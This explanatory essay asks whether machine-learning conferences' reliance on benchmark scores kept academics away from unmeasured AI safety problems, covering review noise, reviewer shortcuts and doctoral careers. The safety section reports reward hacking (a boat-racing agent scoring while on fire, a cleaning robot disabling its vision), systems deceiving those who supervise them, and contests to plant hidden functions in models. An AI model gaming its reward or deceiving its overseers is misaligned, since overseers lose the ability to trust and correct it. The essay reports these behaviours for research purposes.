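# Why machine learning research favours benchmarked problems, and whether that kept academics away from AI safety

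## Benchmarks, conference papers and unmeasured safety problems

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Researchers usually argue for a new method by showing that it scores better than earlier methods on a benchmark, a fixed task with shared data and an agreed way of scoring. They publish most of this work at a small group of selective conferences.

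AI safety research tries to keep capable AI systems from causing serious harm through misaligned goals, misuse or loss of control. Some of this work has long had benchmarks. Between about 2016 and 2020, however, several of the problems that safety researchers wrote about were unmeasured, meaning that they had no accepted benchmark or score when a researcher considered working on them, and few academics took them up. The rewards for better benchmark numbers may have kept academics away from these problems before about 2021, or few academics might have chosen them anyway, for reasons that have little to do with benchmarks.

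### Scores, baselines and the state of the art

The builders of a benchmark first collect examples and record the right answer for each. They might collect 60,000 photographs of animals and label each with one of ten species. They release 50,000 of these as training data, and a program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels. The other 10,000 form the test set, which researchers hold back from training and use only for scoring. They score programs on separate photographs because a program can do well on the training data simply by storing the labels, which doesn't help it with new photographs. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems states the rule in an essay on why benchmarks have worked: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set."

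Authors report the outcome in a table that compares the new method's scores with those of earlier methods. The table below is an invented example covering two benchmarks, the animal photographs and a collection of street signs. Each figure is the percentage of the test set that a method labelled correctly.

| Method | Year | Animal photographs | Street signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline A | 2023 | 91.2 | 96.0 |
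| Baseline B | 2024 | 93.0 | 97.4 |
| Baseline C | 2025 | 94.1 | 97.1 |
| New method | 2026 | 94.6 | 97.2 |

The three earlier methods are the baselines. The state of the art, often shortened to SOTA, is the best published score on a benchmark. On the animal photographs, the new method beats Baseline C, the previous state of the art, by half a percentage point, or 50 more correct answers on 10,000 test photographs. Baseline B, published two years earlier, still has the best score on street signs. The table doesn't show why the new method works, how much computing it needed, or whether a second training run would reproduce the gain.

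Machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet and scored new models on them repeatedly, although statisticians recommend keeping a test set hidden and using it sparingly. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay describes the success of this practice as a puzzle. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that dominated image recognition in the 2010s, the ranking of models held up well on other datasets, although the scores did not. Rankings have become less reliable with language models, which train on so much of the internet that they may have already seen the test questions.

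The same essay dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s, but the practice spread largely because of US government programmes in the 1980s. In the 1960s J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed American spending on machine translation and concluded that researchers were following attractive theories with too little regard for the quality of the translations. Funding for machine translation nearly ended, and in the mid-1970s DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, also stopped funding speech research for about ten years. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) credits Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, with restarting the funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation, and argues that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time. The first DARPA benchmark test of speech recognition dates from March 1987, according to test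 documentation published by the Linguistic Data Consortium. Competing teams worked from shared training data, and in machine translation a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, kept the test data and did the scoring. The computational linguist Mark Liberman calls this arrangement a common task. In his summary, error rates fell by a fixed percentage each year, usually through many small improvements. A speaker at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) recalled that the scheme began as a guard against fraud and turned out to speed up communication and make it easier for newcomers to enter the field.

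### From submission to decision

The main conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for machine learning as a whole, AAAI for artificial intelligence more broadly, CVPR for computer vision, and ACL and EMNLP for language. A paper accepted at one of them counts for about as much as an article in a leading journal does in other sciences.

Suppose a doctoral student finished the new method in the invented table in spring 2026 and decided to submit it to NeurIPS. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026) set deadlines of 4 May for abstracts and 6 May for full papers. The NeurIPS handbook for authors (2026) allows nine pages of main text, including figures and tables, and requires that nothing in the paper identify its authors. The student also fills in a checklist on topics such as reproducibility and ethics, and may add code, data and appendices.

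The conference then assigns the paper to three or four reviewers, who are other researchers in the field, many with submissions of their own in the same round. Each writes a report and gives a numerical score. The student replies in writing, often with extra experiments that a reviewer asked for. An area chair, usually a more experienced researcher who oversees a batch of papers, weighs the reports and the reply and recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs check the recommendations, and the programme chairs who run the conference decide the hard cases.

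Reviewers' scores alone do not decide which papers NeurIPS accepts. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes papers that were accepted despite disagreement among reviewers because an area chair fought for them, and highly rated papers that were rejected because an area chair found serious faults the reviewers had missed. The chairs also noticed reviewers who raised a score only to end a long exchange with authors, then stayed silent or turned critical in the private discussion with the area chair. Chance plays a considerable part in the outcome, and the chairs wrote that growth has made the process noisier.

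Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. In 2025 the conference accepted 5,290 of the submissions, or 24.52 per cent, and had 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs. If each paper received three or four reports, each reviewer wrote roughly three or four on average, and each area chair oversaw about thirteen papers.

NeurIPS scheduled its 2026 decisions for 24 September, about twenty weeks after the submission deadline. It rejects three in four papers, and researchers commonly revise these and submit them to the next main conference. ICLR's deadline is usually in early autumn and ICML's in late January, so a paper accepted on its third submission spends about a year in review. During that year another team may publish a score of 94.9 on the animal photographs, and the student's method would no longer be the state of the art.

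### Safety problems without a score

Public discussion of AI accidents in the mid-2010s focused on extreme cases, such as superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wanted to recast the subject as a set of practical problems "ready for experimentation today". The six researchers worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They defined accidents as unintended harm, and their running example was a robot that cleans an office.

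"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts five problems by where the design goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, so that a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster (negative side effects) or earns its reward in a way nobody wanted (reward hacking). The designer may know the right objective but be unable to check often whether the robot is meeting it (scalable oversight). Or the objective may be sound and the harm may come from learning, as when the robot experiments with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration) or uses strategies learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (robustness to distributional shift).

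Exploration and distributional shift already had a sizable literature in 2016. Amodei and colleagues found less earlier work on side effects, reward hacking and oversight, and aimed only to define these problems more clearly and suggest lines of attack. They attributed the neglect of side effects and reward hacking to the simplicity of the systems of the time. Side effects mostly arise in complex surroundings, and an agent may have to be quite sophisticated before it can exploit its reward dangerously, so researchers rarely encountered either problem. This is an alternative to explanations based on benchmarks, conferences or careers.

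Reward hacking occurs when a program earns reward through behaviour that doesn't achieve its designer's goal. In reinforcement learning, the program, called the agent, acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that raise that number. The designer means the reward to represent a goal, but training favours whatever behaviour earns the most reward. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) recounts how an agent in a boat-racing game got a high score without finishing the race, by going the wrong way, catching fire and colliding with other boats. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and might simply disable its own vision.

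Reward hacking is hard to show in a results table. The score on an ordinary reinforcement learning benchmark is the reward itself, so hacking the reward raises the score. A boat-racing agent that circles for points while on fire, instead of finishing the race, would rank near the top. To catch this, a researcher needs a second measure that tracks the real goal and isn't used in training. The researcher can write one for a toy world, but in a realistic task it is often missing or too expensive, which is why the designer used an imperfect reward in the first place.

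Amodei and colleagues observed that work on reward hacking had been mostly theoretical, and they proposed experiments. One builds on the "delusion box", a device in a simulated world that lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it appears to be succeeding. The experiment would aim to produce an agent that still pursues the external goal. The field was slow to settle on definitions. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Krakovna and colleagues had catalogued dozens of real cases by 2020, and in 2022 Skalse and colleagues formally defined a reward function as hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. A catalogue is useful evidence that the problem exists, but two research groups can't use it to find out whose remedy works better.

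Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising work that people cannot properly check. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot whose real objective might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Training requires many attempts, and nobody has time to inspect each one that carefully. The designer instead uses signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and a robot can satisfy them by sweeping dirt under the rug. By 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues were also worried about claims that people would find hard to check in any reasonable time, and about systems that win human approval by deceiving the people who give it. These problems are hard to benchmark because a test set needs right answers, which the supervisors do not have.

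Researchers can get round this by studying a case in which they know the answer and hide it. Amodei and colleagues suggested training an agent on Atari video games while showing it the true score only a small fraction of the time, then judging it on its total score. They also named a baseline, an ordinary learning algorithm that ignores every episode without a visible score. The proposal has most of what a benchmark needs, but it would measure learning from scarce feedback, and a game score is much easier to trust than a human judgement of a long and difficult piece of work. Side effects also had a small test. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes the AI Safety Gridworlds, a suite of simple simulated environments that includes the task of reaching a destination without leaving the surroundings in an irreversible state. The unmeasured problems therefore lacked an accepted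 score, but for some of them people had already sketched one that others could have adopted.

Hendrycks and colleagues drew up their list five years after the first one, and it takes a wider view of safety, according to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). They define the subject as machine learning research that makes adopting the technology more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme events. They divide it into four areas. Robustness means withstanding attacks and unusual events. Monitoring covers detecting misuse, judging when to trust a model's output and finding hidden functions inside the model. Alignment means building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. Systemic safety applies machine learning to surrounding risks such as cyberattacks.

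The four research areas in "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" differed widely in how easily they could be measured. Robustness already had benchmarks, and the paper asked for harder ones. Research on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when somebody alters the inputs slightly to fool it, had a standard mathematical form in which the attacker may change an input only by a small, fixed amount. The paper warned researchers against relying too heavily on that simplification, since a real attacker has no reason to respect the limit. In monitoring, researchers were already working on out-of-distribution detection, the recognition of inputs unlike those a model was trained on. Alignment was harder to measure. The paper described human values such as happiness, good judgement and autonomy as "hard to define and measure", and noted that clicks and watch time, which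 are easy to measure, often work against those values.

Their remedy was mostly to build the missing tests: new environments, evaluation schemes that catch a model contradicting itself, and contests in which some people plant hidden functions in models and others look for them. They also knew that people game a measure once it becomes a target. Besides the boat race, their examples include students who take easier courses to protect their grades and academics who chase publication and citation counts at the expense of their research.

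## How reviewers use a table of results

A results table lets a reviewer see in a minute or two whether a new method scores higher than earlier ones. Most of a reviewer's other judgements take much longer. To decide whether an idea is original, a reviewer has to know the earlier work or search for it, and to decide whether the experiments support the conclusions, they have to work out exactly what the authors did. Reviewers at the main conferences do this unpaid and alongside their own research, and the load has grown quickly. *Some Ethical Issues in the Review Process of Machine Learning Conferences* (2021) reports that NeurIPS submissions grew by an average of 34 per cent a year between 2014 and 2020, while the acceptance rate stayed about the same.

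### From a hard question to an easy one

*What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?* (Rogers and Augenstein, 2020) describes how this pressure affects reviewers' judgement in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In their account, reviewers have a few hours for each paper, which is too little time to rerun its experiments, so they can't check whether the results would hold up. They could still reject papers with obvious flaws in their methods and pick out ideas worth discussing, but conferences instead ask them to rank all submissions by merit so that organisers can accept roughly the top quarter.

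Reviewers often have to rank papers that have little in common. One borderline paper may have an incomplete evaluation and another a method that works only in a narrow setting, and there is no scale for comparing these faults. Rogers and Augenstein recall an experiment at SIGCOMM 2006, a computer networking conference, where the organisers settled the easy cases first and then assigned up to nine more reviewers to the papers reviewers disagreed on. Comparing those papers reportedly drove the added reviewers almost mad.

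Papers just above and just below the acceptance cutoff also tend to have nearly equal merit. Rogers and Augenstein adopt the computer scientist Thomas Anderson's hypothesis, inferred from citation counts, that merit follows a Zipf distribution. In the simplest version, the tenth-best paper has a tenth of the best paper's merit, and the hundredth-best has a hundredth. If a conference received 1,000 such papers and accepted the best 250, the weakest accepted paper would have 1/250 of the best paper's merit and the strongest rejected paper 1/251, a difference of 0.4 per cent. Even unbiased reviewers with excellent judgement would miss a gap that small. The hypothesis treats citations as a measure of merit, which is doubtful, but any smooth spread of merit over thousands of papers would leave many papers of nearly equal merit on both sides of the cutoff.

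The psychologist Daniel Kahneman observed that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. Rogers and Augenstein suspect that reviewers do this when they judge how good a paper is, a question for which the criteria are vague. A reviewer may instead ask whether the paper has an obvious way to improve, or whether they would have made the same choices as its authors. Rogers and Augenstein point to short papers as a possible sign of this, since these contain fewer experiments and so leave more to ask for. In 2020 EMNLP accepted 24.6 per cent of long papers and 16.7 per cent of short ones. Short papers may also be weaker on average, so the gap is consistent with the suspicion but does not confirm it.

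Whether a paper beats the best published score is an especially easy question to substitute, because the authors have already put the answer in a table. Suppose a reviewer receives both the student's paper from the invented example, which scores 94.6 on the animal photographs against an earlier best of 94.1, and a paper that defines a form of reward hacking and demonstrates it in a toy world. Within minutes, the reviewer can write that the student's method improves on the state of the art on one benchmark and falls short on the other, and can ask for a second training run. For the reward hacking paper, the reviewer must decide whether the definition captures the problem, whether the toy world resembles any real system and whether the problem matters, with no earlier paper to use as a standard. Rogers and Augenstein argue that a paper is harder to judge when it lacks clear predecessors and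 a leaderboard, so its reviewer is more likely to fall back on a shortcut.

Machine learning researchers outside NLP have described the same substitution. In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) complain that conferences already ask reviewers to judge significance, relevance and novelty, but that predictive performance has become an "easily measurable stand-in" for these qualities. They admit that some of their own papers have been rejected for uncompetitive results.

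A higher score is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (Oh, 2026) examined ten public leaderboards that rank models by their average score over many tasks or datasets. It compared the top 20 models on each leaderboard in pairs and checked whether the lead of the model with the better average was more than negligible relative to the variation between tasks, whether that model won on more than 60 per cent of the tasks, and whether reversing the order would require removing more than a fifth of the tasks. In more than half of the comparisons, the leading model failed at least one check. On a version of MMLU, a knowledge test covering 57 subjects, failures were most frequent among the ten best models, where authors are most likely to claim the state of the art.

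### Other shortcuts, and papers that avoid the table

Several other shortcuts that Rogers and Augenstein list would count against a paper on an unmeasured problem. They write that reviewers routinely reject resource papers, whose contribution is a dataset or a benchmark, for that reason alone. Reviewers also mark down narrow topics. By 2020 researchers had written more than 150 studies of BERT, a language model from Google, while a topic such as standardising the spelling of historical texts looked marginal. New ideas also do badly, partly because majority decisions favour work nobody objects to.

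A researcher who took up an unmeasured problem could meet all of these objections at once. The work might have to begin with building a test, on a topic that few others studied, with no earlier method to compare against. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly proposed to build the missing tests, work of a kind that Rogers and Augenstein found reviewers undervaluing. But Rogers and Augenstein were describing NLP conferences, and much early safety research concerned reinforcement learning and image recognition, where reviewers' habits may have differed. They also don't count how often reviewers raise these objections. Their list rests largely on experience and on earlier criticism of peer review, and they introduce some items with "we suspect" or "in our experience".

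The rest of the list has less to do with results tables. Reviewers penalise clumsy English, work on languages other than English and methods outside deep learning, and they are more lenient towards work from famous laboratories. This last item has some statistical support. In *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process*, Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) found strong institutional bias in acceptance decisions, even after controlling for paper quality.

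According to Rogers and Augenstein, reviewers may mark down a paper with a good score if its method looks too simple, because they expect a sophisticated model and take a plain solution as a sign of too little work. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) suggests that reviewers ask themselves, "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" In its example, one paper gets an improvement from a single simple idea and also reports two failures. Another gets the same improvement from three ideas combined and never tests them separately. The simple paper deserves the better review, but a reviewer who rewards complexity would prefer the other.

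Theory papers can do without a results table. Karl and colleagues limit their complaint to papers that propose a method and measure it, and they count proofs, benchmarks, surveys and position papers as valuable in their own right. In 2019 NeurIPS gave its outstanding paper award to a theoretical result by Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos on learning from partly mislabelled examples. A researcher with an unmeasured safety problem could therefore try to reach the main conferences with a proof, if the problem was precise enough to allow one.

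### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the programme chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, tested how much decisions depended on who reviewed a paper. They chose about a tenth of the submissions at random and had two separate committees judge them. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 25.9 per cent.

That figure looks low because both committees rejected most papers, and they often agreed on those. In *The NIPS Experiment*, Price (2014) instead estimated what share of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. (NIPS was the conference's abbreviation at the time.) He assumed that each committee had met its target of accepting 22.5 per cent, which is 37 or 38 of the 166 papers. With 43 disagreements, one committee must have accepted 21 papers that the other rejected, and the other committee 22. Each therefore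 rejected about 57 per cent of the papers the other accepted (21 of 37, or 22 of 38). Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have rejected 77.5 per cent of each other's choices on average.

The 57 per cent figure spread. A post in Communications of the ACM called this share "arbitrariness" and put it at about 60 per cent. Rogers and Augenstein misreport it as the share of all papers on which the committees disagreed. Price had estimated the figure without the full counts, which *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) later published. The committees agreed to accept 22 papers and reject 101. One accepted a further 21 and the other a further 22, so they accepted 43 and 44 in total, more than their target, and each rejected about half of the other's choices. If they had chosen at random at that acceptance rate, each would have rejected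 about 74 per cent of the other's choices. The actual share is well inside the 95 per cent interval Price gave for his estimate, 40 to 75 per cent.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, when the conference was more than five times as large as in 2014. The four programme chairs duplicated a tenth of the submissions and gave the copies to separate groups of reviewers and area chairs, who did not know which papers were in the experiment. The table compares the 2021 results, reported by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, with those from 2014.

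| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Different decisions expected from chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7 per cent of the duplicated papers on average. If both had decided at random at that rate, the first would have accepted and the second rejected 0.227 × 0.773 of the papers. The reverse would have happened equally often, so the chance figure for disagreement is 35.1 per cent.

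NeurIPS's growth had not made its decisions noticeably noisier, but greater selectivity would have. If it had accepted only the papers that a committee recommended for a talk or a highlighted slot, the two committees would have chosen 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers and agreed on three. Raising the acceptance rate to about a third would have cut the share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected from 50.6 to 42.7 per cent.

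Many of the split decisions concerned papers that could have gone either way. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey of area chairs and senior area chairs for papers on which two committees had reached different decisions. In 48 per cent of the responses, they called the paper borderline and said there had been no real disagreement. In other cases, one committee had found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. Some authors also wrote a careful reply only for the copy with the better scores, which could have contributed to the different decisions.

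Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to individual reviewers' opinions. They modelled each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. When they fitted the model to about 6,000 scores from 2014, the variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once they removed strictness, about half of the remaining variation came from quality on which reviewers agreed and half from their individual opinions. Seven years later, they found no correlation between the scores of accepted papers and their citations (0.05, with a standard error of about 0.05), although rejected papers with higher scores did tend to have more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

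### Noise and claims that are easy to defend

Neither experiment recorded what kind of claim a paper made, so they can't show directly whether noisy decisions favour high scores on benchmarks. The argument that they do is an inference about papers near the acceptance line. Such a paper usually needs several reviewers to be reasonably content and an area chair to agree, and all of them can read "94.6 against 94.1" in the same way. If a reviewer doubts the comparison, the authors can run one more baseline during the reply period and send the number. How reviewers judge a claim that a neglected problem deserves attention depends on their taste, which accounted for half of the variation in 2014, and no quick experiment will win over a reviewer who finds the problem uninteresting.

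ICLR publishes its reviews, and its records of authors' replies fit this account. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compares scores from before and after those replies in 2024 and 2025. Scores tended to rise when a reply clarified a point with evidence and to stay the same when it defended the paper vaguely. In 2025 ICLR accepted 55.7 per cent of papers whose average score rose and 7.8 per cent of those whose score stayed the same. Much of that gap may come from the quality of the papers, since good papers are easier to defend.

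Whether the argument holds depends on the paper's expected score, as an invented example shows. Suppose a conference accepts papers with an average score above 6. A safe paper's average varies between sets of reviewers with a standard deviation of 0.4, and a divisive paper's with a standard deviation of 1.0. If both have an expected average of 6.3, the safe paper gets in about 77 per cent of the time and the divisive one 62 per cent. If the expected average is 5.5, the figures are 11 and 31 per cent. Disagreement among reviewers therefore lowers a paper's chance of acceptance when its expected score is above the threshold and raises it when the score is below.

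*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) compares the review scores of accepted and rejected ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Among papers with an average score above 6, the accepted ones had more consistent scores than the rejected ones, which suggests that a single strongly negative review could get a paper rejected. Accepted papers also had more consistent scores among those averaging between 5 and 6. Below 5, the accepted papers had more varied scores, since one or two enthusiastic reviewers could occasionally get a paper accepted.

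Cortes and Lawrence warn against treating consistency as the goal, because committees can agree and still be wrong. Two committees that both chose papers by the length of their reference lists would be perfectly consistent. Since some decisions will be mistaken anyway, variation can prevent the same kind of paper from losing every time. An unusual paper that one set of reviewers dislikes can go to another conference, where the reviewers may like it more. With a 31 per cent chance each time, the divisive paper in the invented calculation would have about a two in three chance of acceptance within three attempts, though these could take a year. A committee's taste alone therefore does not shut the unusual paper out, though the delay may matter to a doctoral student.

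Conferences have rejected papers that researchers later valued, which suggests that strong results do not guarantee acceptance. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) gives several examples. In 2014, NeurIPS rejected knowledge distillation, a widely used way of training a small model to imitate a large one. ICLR rejected Adam, which became one of the standard algorithms for training neural networks, before reversing its decision. Researchers can demonstrate the value of both methods with numbers. The senior author of the best paper at ICLR 2025 said that NeurIPS had rejected it the year before, and that its key contributions had not changed significantly in between.

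### Interviews and review records

Researchers themselves give the most direct reports of pressure to compare with the best model. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), all at the University of Waterloo, interviewed eight computer science researchers (five doctoral students, a master's student and two postdoctoral researchers) about public rankings of language models. All three participants who worked in NLP said that reviewers expect a comparison with the state of the art, and one called it "a tradition". The two who worked on human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, met no such demand, and one explained that the field accepts papers whose models are no longer the newest. The two in systems and privacy research didn't meet it either, because their reviewers look for theoretical guarantees such as formal proofs and limits on how much private information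 a system can leak.

This contrast complicates the explanation that reviewers ask for the best score because they are overloaded. Reviewers in the other fields are presumably busy too, but these participants did not report such requests. A busy reviewer can rely on a results table only where the field has agreed on one, and a habit of asking for it also seems to be part of the cause. The NLP participants also said that reviewers wanted a comparison with the best model, which is a milder demand than beating it. One participant did say that reviewers had asked why the work did not use a larger model, which an academic budget could not have paid for.

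Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight people, too few to establish how common any of this is. They recruited participants through their own department and by referral, and one researcher, himself a master's student in NLP, carried out and interpreted all the interviews. They do not claim that the results generalise, and they note that interviews capture what people perceive rather than what happens to their papers.

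In 2021 ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for the major NLP conferences, added the shortcuts on Rogers and Augenstein's list to its guidelines as things to avoid. In *LazyReview: A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for these shortcuts in 684 reviews of 476 papers from 2022. GPT-4 picked out 1,776 passages from the lists of weaknesses, and researchers with reviewing experience labelled 500 of them by hand. The most common shortcut was asking for extra experiments without a good reason, followed by complaints about novelty and about language errors. Objections that a result fell short of the state of the art were rarer than any of these.

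That ranking is some evidence against the view that reviewers mostly reject papers for failing to top the table, but it has weaknesses. The platform had already told reviewers to avoid that objection, so some may have dropped or reworded it, and a demand for extra experiments can be a demand for another baseline. The labelling was also difficult, and in the last round the labellers' agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The dataset counts kinds of poor objection, so it can't give the share of all reviews that mention the state of the art. For scale, after ACL 2023 the shortcuts as a group made up 24.3 per cent of the problems that authors reported with their reviews.

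Kargaran and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the strengths and weaknesses in reviews of 4,000 ICLR papers into categories, then fitted a statistical model that predicts a review's rating from those categories. A larger coefficient means that a category does more to separate high ratings from low ones. Complaints about novelty had the largest, at 0.47, followed by complaints about experiments at 0.32. Praise for strong results had 0.19, almost the same as praise for novelty at 0.18. Complaints about results, which include complaints that gains are too small to matter, were not among the eleven most informative features.

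Reviewers who criticised experiments often complained of weak or missing baselines, too few datasets, and missing tests of a method's separate parts. They therefore seem to use the results table as much to check what a method was compared against as to see which method won. A paper on a problem that no one has measured would still be at a disadvantage, because it may have no baselines to include. But its authors could expect credit for originality if they persuaded reviewers that the idea was new. The model is only a rough guide. On a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.49, and a version given only the length of the reviews scored 0.43.

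Jung and colleagues found a related split in the ratings from 2022 and 2023, when ICLR asked reviewers to score technical and empirical novelty separately. Papers with more tables and figures tended to score higher for empirical novelty and lower for technical novelty. The count includes every table, even those unrelated to the state of the art. The type of idea seems to matter less. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) sorts research ideas into fifteen patterns and compares 482 papers that conferences chose for talks with 367 that they rejected. The patterns were about equally common in both groups and explained little about which papers got in.

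None of these studies isolates the effect of a state-of-the-art claim on acceptance. Oh found that at major conferences between 2021 and 2025, the abstracts of accepted papers mentioned the state of the art often more than 30 per cent of the time. Oh did not count rejected papers, which may mention it just as often, so the figure can't show whether the claim helped. Kargaran and colleagues and Jung and colleagues included rejected papers, but neither group tested the claim itself, and both describe their results as correlations. For now, the evidence that reviewers reward the claim is testimony from researchers such as Rogers and Augenstein, Karl and colleagues and the participants at Waterloo, with indirect support from the ICLR records.

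A better test would be for conference organisers to give two sets of reviewers different versions of the same paper, one claiming the best score and the other reporting equally sound results slightly below it, and compare the decisions. Researchers could also use ICLR's public archive to compare papers that claim the state of the art with papers that don't but have otherwise similar reviews, although hidden differences in quality would remain. Either test would cover only submitted papers, so it would miss researchers who dropped a problem with no benchmark before writing anything because they expected a bad reception.

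## Doctoral timelines and the choice of a research problem

Doctoral students do much of the practical work in academic machine learning. A student typically develops the method, runs the experiments, writes the paper and appears as its first author. Universities and employers judge students largely by these first-author papers, and a student has only a few years to produce them. Working on a problem that takes a long time to yield a publishable paper therefore sets a student back more than it would a professor with a permanent post.

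### How many papers a career takes

In 2022, doctoral students at leading American departments such as Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon took five to six years to graduate and led a median of two papers at the top conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), or about one every three years. Students who went on to become professors at top universities had usually published at least eight by graduation, and about ten was common. These figures are estimates by people in the field, and students in NLP tend to publish somewhat more. The usual number is probably lower than many students believe, because a few very productive students attract most of the attention.

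No rule sets these totals. In *Throwback Thursday*, an essay he wrote in 2021 while starting a laboratory at the University of North Carolina, Raffel (2026) describes how the expectation builds up. Many applicants to his department's graduate programme, which he does not place among the top five, had already published several papers at leading venues. Supervisors like such applicants because they can start publishing soon after arriving, so other applicants conclude that they need papers too. Committees that hire professors count a candidate's papers and look at where they appeared, although they also weigh the quality of the work, citations and letters of recommendation. The usual ranking of computer science departments counts only papers at selected venues.

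*Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks* (Dies, Liu and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) studied 1,974 computer scientists who started their first tenure-track job at an American university between 2010 and 2020, 445 of them in a top-ten department. The researchers trained models to predict who would reach the top ten from information available before the hire. Adding a candidate's place in the network of co-authors improved accuracy by about 7 per cent over a model given only the candidate's publication record and the rank of their doctoral department. The researchers treat the network as a rough indication of who wrote the candidate's letters. Paper counts are therefore only part of what committees respond to, and a well-connected supervisor seems to help separately. Since everyone in the data got a job, the study can't show how many papers separated these people from candidates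 who got none.

Nobody seems to have tracked, year by year, how many papers new machine learning professors had published when they were hired. The nearest figures cover other groups. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, cite a count of junior evolutionary biologists at the CNRS, France's national research centre, who had published an average of 12.5 papers if they joined in 2005 and 22 if they joined in 2013. *The Current AI Conference Model Is Unsustainable!* (2025) reports that established AI professors publish more than 4.5 papers each a year, double the figure of a decade earlier and more than twice that of other computer scientists. It argues that competition at this pace discourages creativity and risk-taking.

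Averages like these can mislead a hiring committee. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tracked computer scientists who ranked in the top 5 per cent for first-author papers between 2018 and 2020 and who posted first-author papers in both 2021 and 2025. Their mean output rose by about a third between those two years, but the median stayed at two papers a year. A committee that raised its expectations in line with the mean would ask for more than the typical member of even this productive group achieved, and Li and colleagues advise against it. Their data also show a crowded market. The number of people posting computer science papers to the preprint server arXiv rose from about 156,000 in 2021 to about 309,000 in 2025, and more than half of the 2021 authors posted nothing there in 2025.

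Much of this pressure is recent. In the same data, the gap between the most and least productive first authors widened more between 2021 and 2025 than in any other four-year period since 2010. Students who chose their problems between 2016 and 2020 worked in a fast-growing but considerably smaller field, so today's figures probably overstate the pressure they faced.

### Supervisors and their grants

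Most doctoral students work on what their supervisor works on, and supervisors usually work on what they have grants for. A doctoral student in the United States costs about $100,000 a year, so a five-year doctorate costs about half a million dollars. The median computer science grant from the government's National Science Foundation is very roughly the same size. A supervisor with five students therefore needs about five such grants or a share in a larger programme. Companies' awards to academics are usually worth $50,000 to $100,000, enough to support one student for a year at most.

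Grants differ in how much freedom they leave. Even at top departments, professors commonly rely on DARPA, whose grants can be restrictive and come with heavy pressure to deliver. A student on one of DARPA's speech or translation programmes could inherit a benchmark along with a salary. Any funder wants to know how it will recognise success, and an applicant can answer that more easily when a benchmark exists. (How much money funders offered for safety research in particular is a separate matter.)

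A student who leaves the supervisor's topic also loses practical help. Some students at top departments meet their supervisor for only an hour a month and learn a good deal from older students and postdoctoral researchers in the same group. These colleagues can share working code, prepared data and a sense of what reviewers will ask for, but only for problems the group already studies. Li and colleagues found that newcomers whose first computer science paper had an established co-author were 19.2 percentage points more likely to publish again within three years than newcomers who wrote only with each other. This is weak evidence that the help itself keeps people in research, because established researchers may pick the more promising newcomers.

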